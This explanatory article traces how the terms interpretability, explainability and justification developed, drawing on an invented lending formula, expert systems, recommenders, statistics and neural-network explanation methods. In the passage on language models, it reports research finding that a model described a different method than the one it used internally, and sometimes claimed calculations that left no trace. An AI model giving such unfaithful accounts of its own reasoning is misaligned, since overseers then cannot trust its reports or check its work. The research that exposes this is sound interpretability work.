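# Interpretability, explainability and justification in machine learning: what the terms mean and how their meanings diverged

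## What the three words mean, with one example

In machine learning, interpretability, explainability and justification are terms for how people make sense of a model's outputs. A model is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand how it produces its outputs. It is explainable to the degree that someone can account for those outputs in terms a person can follow. A justification is an account of why an output is good or correct, and need not describe how the model reached that output. Many authors treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states that the field has no consensus on exact definitions.

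A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as the facts on a loan application, and returns an output, which may be a class ("refuse"), a score or a piece of text. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts the function's numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A model can have four parameters or many billions.

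### A lender's formula

Suppose a lender trains a very small model and ends up with this rule. Refuse credit when

3L + D − 2Y > 3

where L is the number of late payments on the applicant's record, D is debt in tenths of yearly income, and Y is years in the current job. The example is invented, but it is not far from practice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the US credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a method that also adds up weighted factors (late payments among them), and that the company gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

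An applicant has two late payments, debts worth four tenths of her income and one year in her job. Her score is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, so the lender refuses her application. The other rows show the formula's result when one fact about her changes.

| Application | L | D | Y | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Refuse |
| No late payments | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Grant |
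| No debt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Refuse |
| Four years in the job | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Grant |

She asks why. There are at least three quite different things the lender could tell her.

The lender could give her the formula. She could then check the arithmetic and work out the result for any other applicant, or for herself next year. This is interpretation, and it is possible because the model is transparent, meaning that a person can inspect its workings and understand them directly. Lipton describes a strict version of transparency, simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time; for this formula, it takes a few seconds.

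It may not help her much, though. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a paper on explainable AI and European law, points out that a list of weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, and distinguishes interpretability from explainability for that reason. Even an applicant who is good at arithmetic cannot see from the formula why a late payment should count as much as debt equal to three tenths of a year's income, a ratio that came from the training data.

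The lender could instead say that it refused her because of her late payments. This is an explanation, an account of why the model gave a certain output or how it behaves. The table supports this explanation, since the lender grants the credit without the late payments but still refuses it without the debt. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about explanations between people, and two of his findings fit this answer. People ask why one thing happened rather than another (here, refusal rather than approval), and they expect one or two causes, hardly ever the complete set.

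The last row of the table shows that she would also have got the credit with four years in the job. "You have not been in your job long enough" therefore passes the same test as "your late payments tipped it". Both reasons are true of the model, and whoever writes the letter chooses which one to give.

The same freedom exists in feature attribution, a kind of explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. The obvious numbers for this applicant are +6 for late payments, +4 for debt and −2 for time in the job. But a popular method called SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that and the applicant's score among the inputs. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SHAP with a different credit model. Suppose the average applicant here has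 one late payment, debts of five tenths and three years in the job, which gives a score of 2. Compared with that average, the applicant's late payments contribute +3, her debt −1 and her short time in the job +4, and 2 + 3 − 1 + 4 is again 8. Now the job matters most, and her debt counts in her favour because it is lower than average. The model is the same in both cases, and the numbers differ only because SHAP compares her with the average applicant.

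Some explanations give a rationale instead of numbers. A rationale is a subset of the input presented as the reason for the output. For this application, it might be the single entry "late payments: 2". When the input is text, the rationale is usually a few of the words.

Finally, the loan officer might tell her that she has too little in savings. This may well be a sound reason not to lend, since a borrower without savings can miss a repayment when her car breaks down. But the formula does not include savings. The officer has given a justification, which in Miller's definition "explains why a decision is good" without necessarily describing how it was made. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) states more bluntly that a justification requires no connection to the model.

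A justification for refusing the loan can cite a factor the model used, as in "People who have paid late twice often do so again, and a loan they cannot repay leaves them worse off." Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanation from justification by the speaker's aim. An explanation is meant to tell someone how the decision was actually made, whereas a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to them. They also give an example of how a justification can mislead: a company rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real motive may be to keep out poorer candidates.

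Justification is still a valuable answer. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people subject to a decision want to know both how it came about and whether it was right, and that most technical work on explanation addresses only the first question. The refused applicant might reasonably want to know what justifies the lender in giving so much weight to job tenure, which she can't learn from the arithmetic.

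### Faithfulness and plausibility

The savings remark becomes a problem when the officer gives it as the answer to "why did the model refuse me?". Two terms from research on language-processing models describe the problem. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

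"Too little in savings" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful to this model. If the applicant spends a year building up her savings and reapplies with her record otherwise unchanged, she will have two years in the job and a score of 6, and the lender will refuse her again.

An explanation can also be faithful but hard to believe. "Clearing your debts would not have changed our decision" is true, as the third row of the table shows, yet someone who owes 40% of her income might take it for a mistake. A faithful explanation also doesn't mean that the decision was correct. If a clerk entered two late payments that never happened, "your late payments tipped it" is still a faithful account of a wrong refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, which can give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how they reached it.

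*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes checking whether an explanation is faithful by testing whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer told about the late payments will correctly predict that the same applicant would get the credit with a clean payment record. One told about savings will wrongly predict that a larger bank balance would get her the credit.

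When inputs are correlated, a rule can match a model's decisions without using the same inputs. Suppose that nearly all the lender's applicants with late payments also have small savings. A rule such as "refuse anyone with less than 1,000 in the bank" might then agree with the formula on nine applications out of ten. Older work on copying a model with a simpler one calls faithfulness "fidelity" and often measures it by this kind of agreement, so the savings rule would score well. Rudin (2018) gives a more serious example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the US data. A copy could use race instead and make nearly the same predictions, but it would misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin prefers to call such copies summaries of predictions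 rather than explanations.

### The same questions about a large network

Anyone who can see the formula can sort the lender's possible answers in a minute. The lender could replace the formula with a neural network that has ten million parameters. A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each.

The lender now has a black box, a model whose workings are hidden from the user or too complex to follow. Rudin usefully separates secrecy from complexity. If the lender had kept its small formula secret, the formula would have been a black box to the applicant only until someone published it. Publishing the larger model's ten million parameters would not make its workings easy to follow. A clerk who used each parameter once, at one multiplication a second, would need almost four months of working nonstop to process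 a single application, and would probably still not understand the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the internal state of such functions as millions of interdependent values, possibly too complex for people to comprehend at all.

Much of the difficulty here comes from a model's size, and not only in neural networks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, observes that a plain linear model with hundreds of factors and weights would also be barely explainable to a person. Lipton writes that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

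So the lender can no longer interpret the model by reading it, but can still explain a decision by rerunning the application without the late payments and checking whether the output changes. This doesn't require seeing inside the model. The explanation is weaker than one based on the formula, though, because the formula adds three points for a late payment whoever the applicant is. In a network, the effect of a late payment may depend on every other entry in the application, so what holds for this applicant may not hold for the next one.

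To say more, the lender will usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. Tajouri and colleagues describe a common method called LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small weighted formula to the results. The applicant then receives a formula that looks very much like 3L + D − 2Y, but it describes the network only to the extent that it matches the network's outputs near her application.

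The savings remark is much harder to classify with the network. The formula clearly did not use savings. The network may have hundreds of inputs, and even if savings are not among them, it might approximate them from rent, spending and account fees. The officer's remark, "too little in savings", could be a justification, a faithful explanation or both, and the applicant cannot tell which from the remark alone.

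Language models add a further difficulty because they can write accounts of how they reached their answers. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a sound justification of 95, but it differs from what the researchers found inside the model, although they caution that their tools capture only a fraction of the computation.

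The same is true of a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. Anthropic found internal signs of the intermediate step a model had written down when the problem involved the square root of 0.64. When the problem involved the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. A reader who sees only the text has no obvious way to tell these cases apart.

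Looking inside does not automatically settle the matter either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a recent technique in which one copy of a model puts the network's internal state into English and another copy rebuilds the state from the English. The developers count the description as good if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that the words carry enough information to pick out the state. They might still misdescribe what it does. (A case number lets a clerk fetch the right loan file, and it does not explain the refusal.)

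Šekrst and Geld trust intervention more. When researchers swapped the internal features for "Texas" with those for "California" in a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The answer might not have changed, so the experiment tested the explanation. Šekrst and Geld admit that such a test is laborious and that the features come from a substitute network built to imitate the original. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the general difficulty is that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

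### Disputes about a word and disputes about a model

Two people can agree on every fact about the credit formula and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, because they mean different things by the word. One calls it interpretable because she can do the sum in her head, while the other disagrees because he cannot see why a late payment should count for three points. Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to fix a definition first. A definition won't settle whether the ten-million-parameter network relies on something like savings, because that is a question about what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg make the related point that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", they are making a claim about it that someone has to verify.

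Different disputes therefore need different evidence. Counts of published papers and interviews with practitioners show how people use a word, but a common usage can still be muddled. Researchers can use argument to test whether a definition is coherent, for instance by asking whether it covers both the late payments and the savings remark and requires both to be faithful. Once they have a definition, they can run experiments, such as changing the savings while holding everything else fixed to see whether the output changes.

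Laws and standards fix a term's meaning for a particular purpose. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on credit notices, requires a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a scoring system to give reasons that relate only to factors the system actually scored. The savings remark would therefore not belong in the refusal letter, whatever researchers call it.

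## Early usage in expert systems, recommender systems and statistics

The vocabulary of explanation entered computing largely through expert systems, programs that do not learn from data but give advice by applying rules that engineers write down with a specialist's help. Their builders could read every rule, so expert systems were transparent from the start in the same sense as the lender's formula. Users still could not get some of the answers they wanted, and attempts to fix this led to a distinction between explanation and justification long before deep learning. Over the same decades, statisticians used "explain" and "interpret" for rather different things.

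### MYCIN and the replaying of rules

A group at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, write that it is generally regarded as the first expert system with a real explanation capability. Each of its rules has an "if" part, a "then" part and usually a number for the strength of the conclusion. For example, if an organism has a certain shape and a certain reaction to a laboratory dye, then it is Neisseria, with a strength of 0.8.

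The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions could bear on its identity and checks their conditions. If a condition has no value yet, finding that value becomes a new goal, which the program settles by applying more rules or asking the doctor. It stores these goals and rules in a tree. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands for moving around that tree. WHY moves up from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that produced it.

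During a consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category and displays Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold. If the infection also did not start in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes common gut bacteria. Typing WHY again displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. If the doctor uses HOW to ask how the program established the result of the dye test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

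Scott and colleagues write that where a rule adequately shows why the system did something, an explanation can be a printout of the rule in English. The program generated that English from the rule itself, using templates for about 60 building blocks, so editing a rule also changed its explanation. This kept explanations faithful to the rules with little extra work. However, the explanation routines could not read the part of the program that decides which rule to try next. The programmers wrote their own understanding of it into the routines, so a later change to that part could presumably have made some explanations false without anybody noticing.

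Scott and colleagues, of the MYCIN group, expected most users to ask for the justification of a decision, or the rationale behind it. The program again answered by listing the rules it had used, so the group did not yet use "justification" to mean anything different from "explanation".

### What Rule 543 leaves out

William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, explains why. One of its examples is Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), the evidence is only circumstantial, the type is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

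In the consultation he reproduces, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the user types WHY three times. The table below paraphrases the answers and adds a fourth question, which the program could not answer.

| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why ask about a compromised host? | If the patient is not one, the patient is not immunosuppressed. | Rule 343 |
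| Why does immunosuppression matter? | Without it, the patient has not received corticosteroids. | Rule 395 |
| Why do corticosteroids matter? | With them, the cause may be E. coli, Klebsiella or Pseudomonas. | Rule 543 |
| Why should corticosteroids point to those organisms? | They impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. | Nowhere in MYCIN |

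The answers from the three rules are the trace. They are faithful and would let an engineer find a faulty rule. The last answer is the justification of Rule 543, and Clancey calls this kind of knowledge "support". MYCIN did not need it to run, and its rules did not even record that E. coli is a bacterium.

A shorter rule, against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, has the same gap. The antibiotic settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people dislike, but the rule includes neither the chemistry nor the social fact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that within months of joining the project he wrote an essay on why this rule was so hard to understand.

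Some of the missing reasons concerned the order of MYCIN's steps. The program established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had listed the conditions in that order. The author probably had a good reason for this, but the program contained only the order. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in order of their rule numbers, for no medical reason.

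Clancey doubts that the doctors had the full argument in their heads and the engineers failed to write it down. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. In his account, an experienced doctor goes more or less directly from the data to a conclusion, then uses the causal story to check that everything fits. So the justification of Rule 543, which does not describe how MYCIN reached its answer, may not describe how a doctor would reach it either.

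A justification can be useful even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biologists have since discredited this account, but it remains a good mnemonic. If it were judged only by whether students then made the right diagnosis, it would score well despite being false.

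Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms in 1983, with more emphasis on making something clear than on showing that it is right. By 1993 he had moved further in that direction. He wrote that in the 1970s his group had thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now preferred to call it a post-hoc design rationale, which helps later readers see why somebody wrote the rule but does not prove it correct.

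### XPLAIN and the record of how a program was written

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) defined "justification" as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. He argued that existing systems could describe what they did but could not justify it, because a program can work without the knowledge that justifies its actions. Similarly, a cook can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

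Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. An older version produced explanations by translating its code into English. For example, it described setting the reduction factor to 0.75 and adding high calcium to the list of reasons if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. Swartout (1981) objects in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a similar passage about the thyroid spells out the record-keeping but only hints that the dose will be reduced. When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, its answer was only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium as one step in beginning therapy, which told a doctor very little.

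Programmers could have written better answers by hand and stored them, which Swartout called canned text. He objected that programmers can change the code and the text independently, so nothing guarantees that the program does what the text describes, which is a concern about faithfulness.

His own solution was to have a second program, XPLAIN's automatic programmer, write the advisor and record how it did so. He supplied two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds causal facts, such as that high calcium and low potassium each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis also increases it, and the result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles are general methods with blanks to fill in. One is roughly that if a drug and a finding in the patient can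 both cause the same dangerous change, the advisor should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

The automatic programmer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. For that goal, it picks the principle just described and matches the principle's pattern against the causal facts. High calcium and low potassium both fit the blank for the finding, so the automatic programmer writes a dose-reducing step for each. It keeps splitting goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication, and the tree of goals is saved.

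When a doctor now asks why the system requests a calcium level, the explanation routine finds the principle that put this step in the program and translates the matching facts. It explains that high calcium also increases automaticity, so the system reduces the dose if it observes high calcium. The explanation leaves out record-keeping because the principles mark which steps are medically significant and which are only implementation.

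XPLAIN's justifications cite the medical facts it used to write the advisor's code, so they do not fit neatly into either category suggested by the lender's case. They do not describe what happens when the advisor runs, since the finished program never consults facts about fibrillation while it sets a dose. They also are not stories added afterwards, like the loan officer's remark about savings, because XPLAIN relied on those facts when it wrote the code. They accurately reflect how the program was written, which is an advantage over canned text, but they can still be medically wrong. If Swartout had entered a false causal link, XPLAIN would have written a bad rule and a matching justification for it.

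Swartout designed XPLAIN to ask the developer for numerical weights when causal links needed them. The facts about automaticity can show why the dose should be reduced, but apparently not why it should be reduced by a quarter.

### Explanations built separately from the reasoning

Clancey and Swartout added to the knowledge the system could report. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, made the more radical proposal of treating explanation as a separate problem with its own solution. They complained that existing explanations were little more than traces, and suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it.

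Their prototype, REX, works in stages, as Lacave and Díez describe it. The expert system solves the problem and leaves a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass on. A separate module, with its own knowledge of the field, searches for concepts that would justify those clues, and another module puts the result into words. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the path the expert system followed the "line of reasoning" and the one the explainer constructs the "line of explanation". For a patient on corticosteroids, the line of reasoning would run through Rules 343, 395 and 543, while the line of explanation could run from the drug through weakened defences to bacteria from the patient's own body, even if the rules did not follow that route.

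Wick defends this by comparing it to how human experts explain their decisions. An expert explaining an old decision remembers only some of the steps and fills the gaps from other sources, such as textbooks, and this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good. Wick also sees a practical benefit, since the explainer could present the solution through a simpler strategy when the system's own is too complicated for the user. The field's main dispute is over whether this helps or deceives the user, which depends partly on whether the user knows that the explanation's reasoning differs from the system's.

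Participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether to treat explanation as a primary task, but Wick reports that most of those at the 1993 workshop supported the idea. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) extended the approach from diagnosis to manufacturing.

### Transparency and justification in recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, products or songs. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, treat them as related to expert systems because both give advice that a person may reject. They searched four databases, found 1,209 papers and reviewed 217 of them. They included "justification" as a search synonym for "explanation", which could catch papers that used the words interchangeably.

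*A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007) lists transparency, in the sense of telling the user how the system works, as one of seven possible aims of an explanation. Another is persuading the user. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) contrasts transparency with justification, which gives the user a reason to want the recommended item and may follow a different logic from the algorithm's. In these papers transparency is a property of the explanation, whereas in most later work on machine learning it is a property of the model.

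A small invented case shows the difference. A film site predicts how a user will rate a new film by averaging her ratings of older films, and gives more weight to those that other people rated similarly to the new one. She gave one older film five stars and another two, and their similarities to the new film are 0.9 and 0.3. The prediction is

(0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 4.25 stars

Suppose a recommender system suggests a film to a user because people who liked a film she rated five stars also tend to like this one. A transparent explanation would give that reason. A justification might be that the film is a dark comedy and she usually enjoys dark comedies, which can also be true even though the system didn't use genre to calculate the recommendation.

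Vig and his co-authors built justifications of this kind from the tags that users had attached to films. Their method estimates how well a tag fits the film and how much the user likes films with that tag, then displays the tags that connect the user to the film. They explain that a designer might prefer this to describing the algorithm, which may be hard to explain or a trade secret. A justification also leaves the designer freer to choose what to show.

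Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, had already tried supporting recommendations with even less information, by showing users the system's record of correct predictions for them. This record does not describe the film or the algorithm, but it may still be a good reason to take the advice, just as a patient may reasonably trust a doctor with a good record.

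A justification is easier to accept here than in the lender's letter. The user mostly wants to know whether she will like the film, and she can find out in two hours. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change can lose a year by acting on a reason that the model did not use. But recommenders raise a different problem, because the site may gain from a sale. Nunes and Jannach note that explanations can help users decide better or persuade them towards a particular choice, and a list of appealing tags could do either.

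### Statistics: reading the coefficients

In expert systems, "explanation" already had a second meaning, which was explaining the patient's condition. *Explaining reasoning* (1991), an overview of the field, distinguishes explanation as a way of solving problems from the explanation of a system's reasoning. Lacave and Díez note that in probabilistic expert systems the "best explanation" is the most probable assignment of values to a set of variables, for instance a diagnosis of the disease that would account for a patient's symptoms.

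Statisticians mostly use "explain" in this outward-looking way, about data or the world, and "interpret" for what they do with a fitted model. The standard case is linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Interpreting a weight, or coefficient, means reading it as the change in the predicted outcome when its variable goes up by one unit and the other variables in the model stay the same. An example with six invented borrowers shows why the last condition matters.

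| Income (tens of thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

A regression on debt alone gives

missed payments = 6.4 − 0.83 × debt

so each extra thousand of debt goes with fewer missed payments. Adding income gives

missed payments = 8 + 1 × debt − 2 × income

which fits all six borrowers exactly, and now each extra thousand of debt goes with one more missed payment. The reason is visible in the table. At any given income, the borrower with more debt misses more payments. But people with higher incomes also have larger debts, and they miss fewer payments. In the first equation, debt partly stands in for income.

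The coefficient in the short equation exactly equals the coefficient in the long equation plus the product of two numbers, the omitted variable's effect and the amount it rises with each unit of the included variable. In this sample, income rises by 0.914 for each unit of debt, so the coefficient on debt in the short equation is 1 + (−2 × 0.914), or about −0.83.

Both equations are fully transparent, and both readings describe their equations correctly. Yet someone who wants to know whether debt leads people to miss payments would draw opposite conclusions from them. The second equation doesn't settle the question either, since adding a third variable, such as age, might reverse the sign on debt again. The statistical use of "explains" can also mislead. Debt alone "explains" 69% of the variance in missed payments, which means only that the short equation's squared errors are 69% smaller in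 total than they would be if it predicted the average for everyone.

A regression with fifty variables is hard to interpret even when its coefficients are reliable. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave poor prediction accuracy and difficulty of interpretation as the two reasons for dissatisfaction with ordinary regression. The lasso fits a regression as closely as it can while keeping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values below a limit, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero. When the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves every ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 3.0, −1.2 and 0.4 become 2.5, −0.7 and 0, and the last variable drops out of the model.

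In this work, "interpretable" therefore meant only that a model had few enough variables to show which effects are strongest. In Tibshirani's prostate cancer example, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures. A short list is easier to read, but it has the same problem with correlated variables. If the lasso is run on the six borrowers with a tight enough limit, it keeps income and gives debt a coefficient of zero. A reader might conclude that debt makes no difference, although the missed payments in the table depend on both.

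### Breiman's and Shmueli's disagreements with ordinary practice

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that his colleagues put far too much trust in conclusions drawn from model coefficients. His paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes a data modelling culture, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, and an algorithmic modelling culture. Data modellers assume that a fairly simple random process produced the data, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new data. In the paper's opening picture, the "black box" is nature, which turns inputs into outcomes by some hidden mechanism, whereas later writers used the phrase for the model.

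His case against the first culture starts with the point that conclusions drawn from a model are about the model, and may be wrong if it imitates nature badly. Quite different models can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and several of the resulting regressions may have nearly the same error but differ in which variables they make look important. He gave decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

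Breiman still wanted reliable information about how the outcome depends on the inputs, but he regarded a simple model as just one way to get it. On data about patients with hepatitis, his random forest predicted survival better than a logistic regression did. He then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became. Two variables stood out, and either one alone predicted about as well as both together. Different variables had appeared important in the regression. Breiman was doing post-hoc explanation, though he didn't call it that, and his aim was to learn about the disease. Drawing conclusions about the disease from the forest still requires assuming that good prediction reflects the real mechanism, and not all the critics who replied to him in the same issue accepted that assumption.

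Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses that come from a theory. The term does not refer to explaining the model or its predictions. For example, an economist who believes that debt causes missed payments chooses variables to represent both, fits a model and checks whether the coefficient has the sign the theory requires. Predictive modelling aims to predict new cases accurately, whatever the causes. Shmueli complains that researchers in many fields assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well.

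Her argument uses a standard breakdown of the expected squared error on a new case:

error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of prediction error that no model could remove. Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance comes from estimating the model's coefficients from a limited sample. Someone testing a theory cares mainly about bias, while someone making predictions wants the smallest total error. If the noise is 10, a correctly specified model with no bias and an estimation variance of 5 has an error of 15. A cruder model with a squared bias of 2 and an estimation variance of 1 has an error of 13. A misspecified model is most likely to predict better than a correct one when the data are noisy, the sample is small and the omitted variables have weak effects.

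A statistician and a machine-learning engineer who both ask for an "explanatory model" may well want different things. In Shmueli's sense, explaining requires testing a theory about the world, so a researcher could describe every calculation in a random forest without explaining anything. A study can also explain why people miss payments without examining how a lender's model scored a particular applicant.

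### Michie's criteria and the extraction of rules

In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Donald Michie, a founder of artificial intelligence research in Britain, proposed three criteria for a learning system. The weak criterion requires the system to use sample data to do better on later data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people be able to use those symbols. A lender's system that printed 4,000 correct rules would meet the strong criterion but fail the ultra-strong one if loan officers could not apply them.

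A neural network meets only the weak criterion. Researchers in the 1990s tried to go beyond that criterion with rule extraction, which produces a set of rules or a decision tree that behaves like a trained network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the methods in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. Some methods turn the network's individual units into rules. Others treat the whole network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs.

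The survey scores accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility separately. Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, such as whether a borrower repaid. Fidelity compares them with the network. Comprehensibility is a matter of size: how many rules there are, and how many conditions each one has. (A fourth measure, consistency, asks whether networks from different training runs yield rules that classify new cases in the same way.)

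Fidelity is the share of inputs on which copy and original agree:

fidelity = number of inputs with the same output / number of inputs

An invented test on 100 loan applications shows how it works.

| | Network refuses | Network grants |
|---|---|---|
| Rules refuse | 30 | 5 |
| Rules grant | 7 | 58 |

The rules and the network agree on 30 + 58 = 88 applications, so fidelity is 88%. That figure should be compared with a baseline of 63%. The network grants 63 of the 100 applications, so a rule that granted every application would reach that baseline without using any information about the applicants.

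The figure also does not give the accuracy of the rules. Suppose the network is right about 90 of the 100 borrowers, and the rules disagree with it about 12. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the network is right in all 12, the rules are right about only 78 borrowers. If the disagreements include all ten of the network's mistakes, the rules are right about 98. The rules would then be more accurate than the network, but anyone using them to explain the network would have to count those ten improvements as errors.

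Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied the black-box approach in an algorithm called Trepan, which grows a decision tree using labels from the network instead of the original data. When too few real examples reach a branch of the tree, Trepan generates new inputs and uses the network to label them. A single split can check whether, for example, at least two of three conditions are true, which keeps the tree small. On four problems, including heart disease and the voting records of US Congress members, the trees agreed with the networks on between about 86% and 96% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by counting the splits in the tree and the symbols in those splits.

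Separate scores show the trade-off between fidelity and readability. A longer list of rules can usually copy a network more closely, but a shorter one is easier to read, so an engineer has to decide how much disagreement to accept for a tree that fits on one page. Both scores are also easier to obtain than what they replace. Counting questions requires no human readers, whereas Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires people who try to use the rules. Measuring fidelity doesn't require looking inside the original model, which is how the savings rule could score well as a copy of the lender's formula.

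## Usage in image classification and natural language processing

After 2010, deep neural networks became the dominant method in image classification and then in language processing, and researchers in both fields returned to the question of explanation. An image classifier takes pixel values as input, and unlike the inputs to the lender's formula, no single value means anything by itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 of these values. Vision researchers therefore had to decide what an explanation should consist of, and they tried regions of the picture, names of concepts and English sentences. Language researchers could start from words, which readers already understand. The vocabulary that developed in this period is still in use, although the networks of the 2010s are now obsolete.

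### Saliency maps

The usual image classifier of the time was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across a picture and ends with a score for each class, such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on one class's score. In a linear model like the lender's formula, the sizes of the weights would give this ranking. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so they approximated it with a linear model that holds only close to the picture in question, I₀:

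S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

S(I) is the class score for a picture I. The gradient w contains the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A saliency map displays the size of these rates as a picture, using the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

M(row, column) = max over colours of |w(row, column, colour)|

The map takes one backward pass through the network, and it needs no information beyond the network and the picture.

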